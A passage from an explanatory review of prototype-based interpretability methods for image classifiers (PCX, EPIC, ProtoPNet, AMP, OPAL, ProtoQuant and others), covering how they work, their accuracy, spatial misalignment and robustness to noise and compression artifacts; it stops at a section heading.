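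Dreyer and colleagues warn that covariance estimates become unstable when there are few images. For a layer with 512 units, a covariance matrix contains 131,328 distinct numbers. CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species often used to test prototypes, has about 30 training images per species, and splitting them among several prototypes leaves even fewer for each. A user with so little data can instead measure the straight-line distance to the nearest prototype, which requires no covariances.

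### Finding images that don't belong

A bird classifier outputs a bird species even for a photograph of a kitchen. Dreyer and colleagues used one prototype per class and tested whether a low likelihood would identify images from outside the classifier's classes. Their score is 100 if the method rates every outside image as more unusual than every ordinary one, and 50 if it does no better than chance. Softmax confidence, the usual baseline, is the probability the model assigns to its top class. The Energy method combines the raw scores of all classes into one number.

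| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX, plain distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Softmax confidence | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |

PCX did best on CUB-200, while Energy was slightly better on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Energy's low average on CUB-200 is mostly due to EfficientNet. For the other two networks it scored about 95 and 96, compared with 98 and 99 for PCX. Someone who only wants to detect unusual images therefore has little reason to prefer PCX in general. Its advantage is that the user can also see which units made the image unusual.

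A prediction that raises an alarm can still be correct. PCX flagged two images that the model had labelled correctly. One showed an ostrich behind a fence, and the fence contributed strongly to the prediction, which was unusual for ostriches. The other showed a bald eagle exhibited hanging in a room, and units related to the beak and the usual surroundings contributed little. Such cases are worth checking, since a model that relies on a fence may fail on an image with a fence and no ostrich.

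### When the typical prediction is the problem

A prediction can also be typical of its class and still rest on the wrong evidence. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a grey Chinese watermark across them. When Dreyer and colleagues computed a prototype for "carton" in a VGG-16, the most relevant unit was one they identified with this watermark. Looking for outliers would not reveal the problem, because the watermark is part of the model's usual evidence for a carton.

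This shortcut was known before PCX. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits earlier work that found it in the same kind of network by clustering heatmaps. *Mark My Words* (2023) examined the class outputs of 20 networks trained on ImageNet and found several in which some outputs almost perfectly separated images with Chinese watermarks from images without them. It also cites a study by Li and colleagues in which adding transparent Chinese watermarks to test images reduced the performance of models by 10.6% on average. This result supports the reading of the carton prototype better than the prototype alone does, because it shows the effect of adding the watermark.

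The same class had a cluster of outliers that showed cartons with cats in them. Cat features raised the "carton" score for these images, and the model was highly confident in its answer. When PCX used eight prototypes, one of them represented the cartons with cats. The number of prototypes therefore partly determines whether PCX treats a group as an exception or as a typical case.

In another example, a VGG-16 labelled a blurry photograph from an unrelated collection of scenes as "Windsor tie", and PCX failed to flag it. Comparing the photograph with the nearest prototype showed why, since a unit that responds to blur was highly relevant to both. Many training images of Windsor ties have low resolution, and the model had apparently learned to treat blur as evidence for a tie. A user could test this by blurring pictures of other objects and checking whether the "Windsor tie" score rises.

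Some prototypes revealed errors in the labels. The class "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, contains photographs of tigers, and "passenger car", which should contain railway carriages, includes buses. For one correctly labelled cat asleep on a blanket, the nearest prototype was a tiger. Other prototypes revealed a side effect of automatic cropping. In the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, cropping had removed some soldiers' heads from the photographs, and the model had learned to use their uniforms to identify the class.

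*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) applied PCX to medical data into which researchers had inserted artifacts. The contaminated images could form a coherent group without standing out as outliers. For the class "non-disease", PCX found a prototype whose example images all contained the artifact. This is stronger evidence than a convincing example from ImageNet because the researchers knew where the artifact was. However, someone still had to identify what the images shared by looking at them.

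### What the units leave ambiguous

Dreyer and colleagues treat each neuron or channel as one concept and name it by looking at the images for which it was most relevant. In the carton example, they describe one VGG-16 unit as responding to spider webs, or thin lines, and suggest that the writing on cartons or the watermark may also trigger it. A prototype with a high value for this unit doesn't show which of these mattered.

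Olah and colleagues studied a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Images of cats and cars can have the same value for such a unit. Fitting more clouds may separate these images if their values differ for other units, but the unit itself remains ambiguous. Summing relevance over all positions also loses the location, as averaging activations does.

PCX can use a dictionary of concept directions instead of neurons, in which case *ν* contains the relevance of each direction. Dreyer and colleagues consider the choice of directions an open question. They chose neurons because neurons reproduce the activations exactly, whereas methods such as non-negative matrix factorisation only approximate them.

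*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) chooses new directions without changing the model's predictions. It multiplies the activation vector at every position by an invertible matrix *U* and the weights of the final layer by the inverse of *U*, so the two operations cancel out. Suppose a layer has two channels with activations (3, 4), and the weights for "blue jay" are (2, 1). The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. A rotation can turn the activations into (5, 0) and the weights into (2, −1), and the score is still 5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 10.

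The rotation does change the **purity**, which is one channel's activation divided by the length of the whole vector, measured at the position where that channel is most active. In the example, the second channel had a purity of 4/5 = 0.8 before the rotation, and the first channel has a purity of 5/5 = 1 after it. EPIC adjusts *U* to increase purity for the images that activate each channel most. It then shows five training images per channel as prototypes, with boxes around the active regions. The images for a channel often looked unrelated before the adjustment and more consistent after it.

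Any invertible matrix would leave the predictions unchanged, so the guarantee about predictions does not show that the new channels make sense to people. Borycki and colleagues tested the explanations on people, with 60 participants for each dataset. Participants saw an ImageNet photograph with its explanation and judged whether the model was right. They recognized 64% of the correct predictions but only 45% of the wrong ones. For birds, the figures were 61% and 29%. The paper lists 71% and 45% for a common type of heatmap on ImageNet, so prototypes did not help people catch more mistakes there than the heatmap did. When participants were asked which of the two most likely classes the model had chosen, they were right 57% of the time on ImageNet and 55% on birds, against 50% for guessing.

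EPIC also works only with networks that average each channel over all positions and then apply a single linear layer, because the cancellation fails otherwise. PCX has no such requirement, because it measures relevance without changing the network.

### Prototypes without the training images

A hospital may share a classifier but not the patient images needed to find prototypes. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, creates the examples with an image generator instead. For each channel, it starts with the class name whose generated images have the highest purity. It then alternates between adjusting the numerical version of this text, so that the generator produces purer images, and adjusting *U*. Penalties keep the text close to the original class name and discourage nearly identical images.

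In a test of ProDG on ImageNet, participants chose the better of two explanations 73% of the time. The paper compares this with 57% for EPIC, but the tasks were different. One of ProDG's two explanations came from randomly chosen classes, which should be easier to reject than the model's second choice. In a more direct comparison, participants ranked three methods by how well they explained the model's decision. The differences were small, with average ranks of 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for an earlier method called InfoDisent, and 2.20 for EPIC, where 1 is the best.

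Generated images also lack some of the evidence that made PCX useful. The watermark was visible in the "carton" prototypes because PCX showed real training images. A generator that starts from the word "carton" might never draw a watermark, even if the channel responds to one. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may work poorly for concepts it has not learned, so specialised fields would need their own generator.

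### Adding prototypes by replacing the last layer

The final layer of an ordinary classifier contains one weight vector per class, but Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, show that these vectors make poor prototypes. In a ResNet34, the average cosine similarity between a class's weights and its images was about 0.5 on three datasets. Using one k-means centre per class instead of the weights raised it to between 0.79 and 0.93. Training adjusts the weights to separate the classes, which doesn't require each vector to point at the middle of its class.

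Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore tested a version in which the last layer gives each image the class of its nearest k-means centre. On CUB-200, this only reduced accuracy from 79.1% to 78.6%. They also clustered the vectors of individual patches and had the patches vote on the class, which gave 75.2% accuracy. Adding information from earlier layers produced more detailed maps of the image, but accuracy fell to 52.8%. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) also finds prototypes by running k-means on patch vectors, using the whole training set at once so that each region of an image can be matched with a recurring pattern.

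*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the rest of the network frozen. It learns a fixed list of prototypes from the network's patch vectors, matches each patch with the most similar prototypes, and trains a new final layer to calculate the class from the best matches. With a ResNet-50, it reached 82.5% accuracy on CUB-200, compared with 84.5% for the original network. *Tell me why* (2025) uses a similar design for vision foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. In both methods, the new final layer has no negative weights, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class.

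A replacement classifier can have almost the same accuracy as the original and still disagree with it on particular images or rely on different evidence. Its prototypes explain its own decisions, and they provide information about the original only for the layers that both share. PCX and EPIC don't change the original classifier's predictions, so they are better suited to finding out why a model already in use made a mistake.

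Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) object in *OPAL* that prototypes for a frozen classifier can only be as good as the features it has already learned. This is a drawback for anyone who wants an easily understood classifier, and it is the main argument for training the network and its prototypical parts together. For an audit, however, the features should stay as they are. If a model has mixed up watermarks with cartons, correcting its features before explaining it would hide the fault.

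## Building prototypes into the classifier

Researchers can train a classifier that uses prototypes from the start, instead of explaining a finished one. Chen and colleagues built such a network, called **ProtoPNet**, short for prototypical part network. Networks of this kind need a new training run and are sometimes less accurate than ordinary ones.

### From patches to a class score

ProtoPNet adds two small layers to the convolutional layers of an ordinary network. Together, these layers turn a bird photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patch vectors. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB-200. Each prototype *p* is a vector of the same length as a patch vector *z*.

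For every prototype and every patch, the network calculates the squared distance *d² = ‖z − p‖²*, which adds up the squared differences between their entries. It then converts the distance into a similarity:

*s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))*

The logarithm is the natural one, and *ε* is a small constant that keeps the similarity finite when a patch matches perfectly. If *ε* is small enough to ignore, the formula gives:

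| *d²* | *(d² + 1) / d²* | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.22 |

Similarity rises steeply for close matches and hardly changes for poor ones. One patch at a squared distance of 0.1 adds more than ten patches at a squared distance of 4 add together.

Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per patch, and the network keeps only the highest. A wing prototype therefore scores the same wherever the wing is in the picture, and a second matching wing adds nothing to the score. The 49 values also form a heatmap, and the user sees a box around the region where they are highest.

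The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. At the start of training, the weight is 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Suppose the clay-colored sparrow has a head prototype and a wing prototype, with squared distances of 0.1 and 0.5, and Brewer's sparrow has one head prototype with a squared distance of 4. The scores are:

*Clay-colored sparrow: 2.40 + 1.10 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 3.39*

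*Brewer's sparrow: 0.22 − 0.5 × (2.40 + 1.10) = −1.53*

The network chooses the clay-colored sparrow. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.50 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.39 to a prototype of its wing.

### Training and the projection step

Training has three stages. In the first, the prototypes and every layer except the last are trained together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the loss includes two penalties based on distance. The cluster penalty is low when each training image has at least one patch close to some prototype of its own class, and the separation penalty is low when the image's patches are far from the prototypes of other classes.

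The second stage is the **projection step**, which swaps each prototype for a real patch vector:

*p ← the z closest to p, among all training patches of the same class*

Without the projection, a prototype could lie at a point in activation space that matches no real image, and any picture of it would be an approximation. But moving the prototypes also changes the similarities. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the top class leads by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of almost 14 points, more than twice the woodpecker's highest similarity. The theorem is reassuring for confident predictions, but users still have to measure accuracy after the projection.

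The third stage adjusts only the last layer and pushes its negative weights towards zero. This makes the network less likely to classify a bird as one species merely because it doesn't look like another. If those weights reached exactly zero, the two sparrows would score 3.50 and 0.22.

### What the displayed similarities guarantee

PCX extracts prototypes from a model that is already trained, so they summarise predictions that the model makes without them. ProtoPNet instead computes its prediction from the similarities that the user sees, so nobody has to test whether the explanation matches the calculation. If the sparrow's wing had a similarity of 0 instead of 1.10, the sparrow's score would fall by exactly 1.10.

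*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable. The last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful, representative parts of the data. Only the first two follow from the design. A user can check the sum without knowing which property of a wing patch produced the similarity, or whether pixels outside the box affected it.

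The screen also usually shows far fewer prototypes than the calculation uses. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) measured how many prototypes must be listed to guarantee the prediction. Their simplest method lists prototypes in descending order of similarity, so each unlisted prototype could have any similarity between zero and the lowest listed value. The method stops when no combination of these possible values would let another class win.

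Suppose each species has two prototypes, with weights of 1 for its own species and 0 for the others. If the list contains only the sparrow's head similarity of 2.40, a rival species could score up to 2 × 2.40 = 4.80. Adding the wing similarity of 1.10 raises the sparrow's score to 3.50 and limits every rival to 2 × 1.10 = 2.20, so the prediction is certain.

On CUB-200, ProtoPNet needed an average of 314 prototypes for this guarantee, far more than the ten for the predicted class and too many for most people to read. PIP-Net, a later design, needed only 18. Soria and colleagues attribute its short explanations to its last layer, which has no negative weights and many zeros. They tested the networks before removing redundant prototypes, a step that would shorten the lists. The guarantee also covers worst cases that may never occur, so a shorter list can still be a fair summary.

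### When prototypes settle on the same region

ProtoPNet's training penalties do not require the ten prototypes of a class to differ. The cluster cost is satisfied once each image has one patch near one of them. Several prototypes often settle on the same region, usually the most distinctive one. This is called **prototype collapse**. If the sparrow's wing prototype moved to the head and also reached a similarity of 2.40, the class score would rise from 3.50 to 4.80. Training could therefore reward the move, although the user would see the same evidence twice.

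*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to **neural collapse**, a pattern that appears late in the training of classifiers. The usual penalty for wrong answers keeps pulling the activation vectors of each class together and pushing the classes apart. In the limit, every vector in a class lies at the class mean. The mean is then the best position for each of the class's prototypes, so they all converge on it.

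The argument assumes that patches of heads, wings and background end up with the same vector. If the vectors became identical, no set of prototypes could be used to distinguish a head from a wing. The argument therefore makes more sense as an account of the pressure on the prototypes than as a description of a trained network.

Earlier designs added a penalty for similar prototypes, but Jia and colleagues argue that the pressure to classify correctly can overpower it. Their method, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes it impossible for the prototype vectors of a class to coincide. They must all have length 1 and be at right angles to one another:

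*UᵀU = I*

The columns of *U* are the prototypes of one class, and *I* is the identity matrix. The set of matrices that satisfy this rule is called the Stiefel manifold. After each training update, the method moves *U* back onto it.

AMP also replaces distance with a squared dot product. The score for a class is:

*score = σ₁ max (u₁ · f)² + σ₂ max (u₂ · f)² + …*

Each maximum is over all patch vectors *f* in the image, and each *σ* is a learned, non-negative weight. Suppose a class has prototypes *u₁* = (0.8, 0.6) and *u₂* = (−0.6, 0.8), and a patch has the vector (2, 1). The dot products are 2.2 and −0.4, and their squares are 4.84 and 0.16. Squaring removes the sign, so a patch vector pointing directly away from a prototype scores as high as one of the same length pointing directly towards it.

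Prototypes at right angles to each other can still point in many different directions. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the same patch would score 4 and 1. The total is 5 in both cases, but the user would see the evidence divided differently. Two prototypes at right angles can also respond to the same region, since a patch with the vector (3, 3) would score 9 on both of these. Jia and colleagues therefore add two penalties, one for responses that spread across the image and one for prototypes whose heatmaps overlap. A third penalty pushes unneeded weights *σ* to exactly zero. Each class started with ten prototypes, but most bird images ended up using three.

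Removing the right-angle rule reduced accuracy on CUB-200 from 88.4% to 85.2%. It also reduced consistency, which measures how reliably a prototype lands on the same body part in different images, from 76.8 to 65.0. The rule helps, but consistency doesn't measure collapse, because ten prototypes that always landed on the beak would be perfectly consistent. A study with 50 participants provides more direct evidence. They judged how distinct the regions were, among other things, and AMP did better than ProtoPNet.

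### Fixed prototypes that compete for patches

OPAL, a method by Carretero and colleagues, fixes the prototypes before training. Each class receives five axes of a new space, so 200 bird species need 1,000 axes. Each prototype is a vector with a 1 on its own axis and 0 everywhere else. Training changes the features until the right patches line up with the right axes.

The network converts each patch vector into 1,000 numbers, one per axis, and rescales them with a softmax so that they are positive and add up to 1. A higher score for one prototype on a patch therefore leaves less for the others. If all five prototypes of a class responded equally to the same patch, none could score more than 0.2 there, but each could score close to 1 if they responded to five different patches.

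OPAL then keeps the highest value for each axis and scales the resulting list to length 1. It compares this list with an anchor for each class, a vector of length 1 with equal values on the class's five axes and zeros elsewhere. The cosine similarity to the anchor is 1 if the evidence is spread evenly over all five axes, but only 1/√5, or about 0.45, if it all lies on one, so the anchor favors the use of all the class's prototypes. OPAL predicts the class with the nearest anchor. Training needs only one stage and no extra penalties.

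Carretero and colleagues measured collapse directly, with a score of 0 if all the prototypes for a class peak at different positions and 100 if they all peak at the same one. With right angles but no competition, the average score was between 72 and 94 on five datasets. Adding competition reduced it to between 0.1 and 4.9. This is strong evidence that right angles between prototypes aren't enough to prevent collapse in OPAL. It is only indirect evidence about AMP, because OPAL has a learned layer between its patch vectors and its axes, and that layer can map the same beak feature to all five axes.

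AMP and OPAL both drop the projection step. AMP displays the training patch that responds most strongly to each prototype but leaves the prototype unchanged. OPAL illustrates each axis with patches from several images. ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, learns a list of prototypes for a frozen network, moving each one towards the middle of a group of similar patches. In all three methods, the predicted class still depends on the similarities, but the displayed patch is an example of the prototype and no longer identical to it.

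### The price in accuracy and training

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary versions of six networks on cropped bird photographs. ProtoPNet was more accurate with two of the networks and at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate with the others. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes for the user to inspect.

Newer results on CUB-200 show a small loss or even a gain. In this table, the ordinary classifier and the prototype version use the same base network:

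| Method | Results from | Base network | Ordinary | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Chen and colleagues | ResNet34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPNet | Jia and colleagues | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| AMP | Jia and colleagues | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| OPAL | Carretero and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| ProtoQuant | Janusz and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% |

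The gains depend heavily on the baseline. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, the baseline is 84.2% in the OPAL paper and 88.4% in the ProtoQuant paper, and OPAL beats only the first. The baselines differ more for ResNet-50. OPAL raised its accuracy from 72.6% to 80.8%, but Janusz and colleagues report 84.5% for the ordinary network. Some of OPAL's advantage may come from a training recipe that suits it better than the ordinary classifier. AMP's ResNet-50 had also been trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, which should help with birds.

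Consistency scores for the same model also differ between papers. ProtoPNet has a consistency of 56.0 on CUB-200 according to Jia and colleagues, but 28.3 in the comparison by Carretero and colleagues. AMP's 76.8 and OPAL's 50.5 therefore don't show which of the two has more consistent prototypes.

On ImageNet, which has far more images and classes, the prototype versions were slightly less accurate. OPAL reached 76.1%, compared with 76.7% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. ProtoQuant lost 3.0 points with ResNet-50 and 0.6 with a vision transformer.

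ProtoQuant avoids most of the retraining. With the base network frozen, one pass through the bird images took 11.5 seconds, compared with 22.0 when the whole network was trained. ProtoQuant reached 87.8% accuracy on CUB-200 with all 3,000 prototypes, but accuracy fell to 67.2% when Janusz and colleagues shortened the explanations by keeping only the ten prototypes with the highest weights for each class. Further training brought it back to 86.1%.

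## Reading a prototype and finding which property matters

A short list of prototypes only helps users who read each one correctly. Chen and colleagues wanted ProtoPNet's explanations to match how people describe their own reasoning, for example that a bird's head looks like a typical clay-colored sparrow's. But if a prototype's patch shows a red wing, the match could depend on the red, the outline of the wing or the bars on its feathers, and users can't tell which from the picture alone.

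### Changing one property at a time

One way to find out is to alter the photograph and check whether the similarity falls. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, do this for five properties. They shift the hue, reduce the saturation, lower the contrast, bend shapes by moving pixels along a wave, and smooth away fine texture with a denoising filter. For one prototype and one photograph, the importance of a property is:

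*importance = g − ĝ*

Here *g* is the similarity to the original photograph and *ĝ* is the similarity to the altered one, both measured at the same patch. If the red wing's similarity falls from 4.0 to 1.5 when the hue changes, but only to 3.8 when the shape changes, then hue has an importance of 2.5 and shape has an importance of 0.2, so the match depended mainly on colour.

Nauta and colleagues describe a prototype in general by averaging this number over all training images, weighting each image by its original similarity. Without the weights, photographs that don't contain the part would pull the average toward zero. Suppose the new hue lowers the similarity by 2 in a photograph where it was 4, and by 0.1 in one where it was 0.5. The plain average is 1.05, but the weighted average is (2 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 4.5 = 1.79, which is closer to the effect when the part is present.

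Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes for birds. One prototype showed webbed feet, so a person would probably assume that shape mattered, but hue scored as more important. The test photographs of other species that matched it best showed red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue had little importance. Its best matches from other species had dark and light stripes around the eye. These matches are useful evidence because they came from test images, while the general scores came from training images. Prototypes that look the same can also depend on different properties. Of four white pelican prototypes, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

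The scores depend on how strongly each property changes. Nauta and colleagues tuned the five alterations to move the network's activations by the same average distance, and kept them mild so that the images would still resemble the network's usual inputs. A prototype that still matches after a small shift from red to orange might not match after a shift to blue. The alterations also overlap, since denoising can soften an outline as well as remove texture. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *This Looks Like Those* that a high score for texture doesn't identify the texture.

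### A separate branch for colour

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from shape and texture within the classifier itself, which has two branches. One receives a greyscale photograph, so it can use shape and texture but not hue. The other receives a 28 by 28 pixel colour version and processes each pixel separately, so it can use colour but not outlines.

For every prototype, each branch produces a map of scores between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the two maps position by position and keeps the highest product. The class score is the average of these highest products over the class's prototypes. If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour at the best position, the product is 0.18, and the user can see that colour matched poorly. The display shows grey patches, coloured patches and a bar of typical colours.

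LucidPPN also assigns its prototypes to the same body parts in every species, so the user can compare the bellies of two similar birds directly. It learns the parts from PDiscoNet, a separate network that divides objects into regions. Carretero and colleagues criticise this dependence on an external model, which adds a training step and can carry mistakes in PDiscoNet's regions over to the prototypes.

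To test how much the networks rely on colour, Pach and colleagues changed the hue of bird photographs while preserving the brightness of each pixel. They compared LucidPPN with PIP-Net:

| Network | Accuracy, original colours | Accuracy, changed hue |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN, greyscale branch only | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| LucidPPN, both branches | 81.9% | 71.7% |

The wrong colours could not affect the greyscale branch, because its input stayed the same. Colour raised the full network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 1.6 points, but the wrong colours lowered it by 10.2 points. This is probably because the network multiplies the colour and shape scores, so a colour score near zero cancels even an excellent match in shape. For car models, which come in many colours, the colour branch made no difference to accuracy.

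Pach and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is incomplete, because shape, texture and contrast remain mixed. A greyscale image also preserves brightness, so the difference between a black wing and a white one still reaches the branch for shape and texture. LucidPPN was less accurate than PIP-Net on birds (81.5% against 84.3% in the main comparison) but more accurate on cars (91.6% against 88.2%).

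### Several patches for one prototype

Another approach is to show more examples. Ma and colleagues replace the single point that represents a prototype with a ball in activation space and display the training patches inside it. Every patch in the ball receives the same similarity score, which is the value at the ball's edge. If that value is 1.10, patches at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.3 from the centre both score 1.10, instead of 2.40 and 1.47. A patch outside the ball, at a squared distance of 4, still scores 0.22.

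The classifier therefore treats all the displayed patches the same. In a display of nearest neighbours, by contrast, the fifth patch may match noticeably worse than the first. The ball also makes ProtoPNet's projection step unnecessary, since no single patch has to represent the prototype.

Training uses one penalty to draw several prototypes towards each training image and another to keep the balls small. Ma and colleagues tried three starting radii with ProtoPool, a network whose classes share 202 prototypes. With a radius of 4.0, only about 61 of the balls contained any training patches, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5% after they removed the empty ones. With a radius of 4.5, about 188 balls contained patches, and accuracy stayed at 85.2% after they removed the rest. A much larger ball would collect patches that have little in common. Across several networks, balls and single patches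 gave similar accuracy.

ProtoPNet explained its classification of a male ruby-throated hummingbird with a patch that contained a red throat, which a user would naturally take to be the evidence. The ball version showed several patches, and the throat was red in some and grey in others. Ma and colleagues suggest that the prototype represents something broader, including the grey head and the transition to the white breast. The extra patches are evidence against reading the prototype as just a red throat, but they don't narrow it down to one property.

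More examples can only rule out properties that vary among them, so ten wings that are all red and barred help no more than one. Photographs of a single species often have this problem because its colours and markings occur together. Shared prototypes have an advantage here because patches from different species may vary more. A written description, or test images that combine the properties in new ways, can help the user narrow down which property matters.

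### Evidence outside the box

The user may also be looking at the wrong place. ProtoPNet draws its box around the highest 10% of the values in its heatmap, so the box always covers at least a tenth of the image, even if the match depends on a single claw. The box can also be too small, because each patch vector depends on a region of the photograph that may extend beyond it. A branch in the background can therefore affect the similarity score for a wing.

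Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) call this problem **spatial misalignment** in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph, they take the prototype with the highest similarity and draw its box. An algorithm then changes the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each meant to lower the similarity. If only the pixels inside the box mattered, the similarity would stay the same.

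Janusz and colleagues report results for several networks on this test. The shift is 0% if the box stays in place and 100% if the old and new boxes don't overlap.

| Network | Fall in similarity | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
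| ProtoQuant, convolutional | 6.8% | 11.7% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 0.07% | 20.3% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.11% | 0.37% | 83.7% | 67.2% |

With ProtoPNet, a similarity of 5 would fall to about 3.8 although nothing inside the box had changed. An algorithm searches for the most damaging change outside the box, so the test measures how much the background can influence the match, not how much it does in ordinary photographs.

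The two transformer rows show why a user needs more than one of these measures. In ProtoQuant, the similarity hardly changed but the box moved a lot, which Janusz and colleagues attribute to inaccurate methods for drawing it. In InfoDisent, the similarity and the box were both stable, but accuracy fell by 16.5 points. Other prototypes must have changed enough to alter the decision, so a stable box around the strongest prototype doesn't make the whole explanation reliable.

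As a remedy, Sacha and colleagues run each training image through the network twice. The second time, they hide everything outside the active region of one prototype, and they penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles in the training images with grey or noise. Together, these changes made all four networks they tested more robust, with the largest gain for ProtoPNet. The second pass lengthened training by about 40%.

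Misalignment was also lower with VGG-16, whose patch vectors depend on smaller regions. TesNet did well even without the remedy. Sacha and colleagues removed two of its special training penalties and found little change, so they suspect its robustness comes from comparing patches with prototypes by projection instead of distance.

### When the model's idea of similar is not ours

"This looks like that" also assumes that the network's similarity scores match what looks alike to the user. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the network can score image regions as similar when they look different to the user, and as different when they look alike.

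They first made ProtoPNet match patches that look nothing alike to a person. Starting with a photograph of a correctly classified bird, they chose a prototype that the network had sensibly located, such as a head. They then added noise designed to lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, so the photograph looked the same to people. In one example, the network then found the head prototype on the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before, and still predicted the right species.

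Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works on 200 correctly classified photographs. For each, they tried to move the five prototypes with the highest similarity, and counted a success if at least one became more similar to the new place than to the old one. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. The count is generous, since one prototype in five was enough, but it shows that almost any photograph is vulnerable. Training on images with similar noise reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points.

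Such noise doesn't arise by accident, so the second experiment is more worrying for everyday use. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved their training images with strong JPEG compression, which leaves small artifacts that people barely notice. Something similar could happen if a hospital collected images of different diseases from different machines.

When Hoffmann and colleagues gave the trained networks an uncompressed version of a compressed test image, the similarity to the leading prototype could drop sharply, and other prototypes often took its place. Accuracy was between 80% and 82% when the test images had the same pattern of compression as the training images, but between 45% and 50% when none were compressed. ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs reached 76% to 80%. The higher accuracy on the compressed set suggests that the networks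 had used the artifacts to narrow down the species, although the user would have seen only boxes around heads and wings.

This problem takes less work to fix. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed random training images from every species, compression artifacts no longer indicated the class. Accuracy was between 75% and 78% on both versions of the test set. The similarities also became more stable, although some unexpected changes remained. Someone who suspects a hidden difference between data sources can check by saving the same image in several formats and comparing the prototypes.

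### Listing enough prototypes to fix the prediction

A user could read every displayed prototype correctly and still not know why the network chose one class over another, because too few prototypes were shown. An **abductive latent explanation** is a list of facts about an image's activations that guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the remaining activations have. The method described earlier lists prototypes in order of similarity until no other class can win. Soria and colleagues also study versions that use distances in activation space to work out what the unlisted similarities could be.

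Suppose a patch is 0.3 away from the sparrow's head prototype, which is 2 away from a rival species' prototype. By the triangle inequality, the patch must be between 1.7 and 2.3 away from the rival prototype. ProtoPNet's formula then puts the patch's similarity to the rival prototype between 0.17 and 0.30, so the explanation doesn't need to list it. A second version uses several known distances. Each one places the patch on a sphere around a prototype, and the patch must lie where the spheres meet, which further narrows the range of possible similarities.

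A rival prototype's score is its highest similarity to any patch, so the explanation has to limit the rival's similarity to every patch in the image. For ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid, that takes at least 49 facts, each about one pair of a patch and a prototype. On birds, the simple method's explanations for ProtoPNet averaged 314 prototypes and took about one second per image. The triangle inequality needed 1,950 pairs, and the intersecting spheres needed 1,349 pairs and about 41 minutes. The order was the same on a dataset of flowers, with 199 prototypes for the simple method, 5,273 pairs for the triangle inequality and 675 pairs for the intersecting spheres.

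Using the geometry shortened TesNet's list on flowers from 295 prototypes to 187 pairs, but both geometric methods ran out of time on birds. Averages can also hide large differences between images. For birds, PIP-Net averaged 18 prototypes with a standard deviation of 38.

The guarantee applies to the last steps of the calculation. Any image whose activations satisfied the listed facts would receive the same class. But the facts concern activations, not pixels, so compressing the image differently could make them false without visibly changing the bird. The user could also misread the patches in the list, even if the list is complete.

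### What people can predict from prototypes

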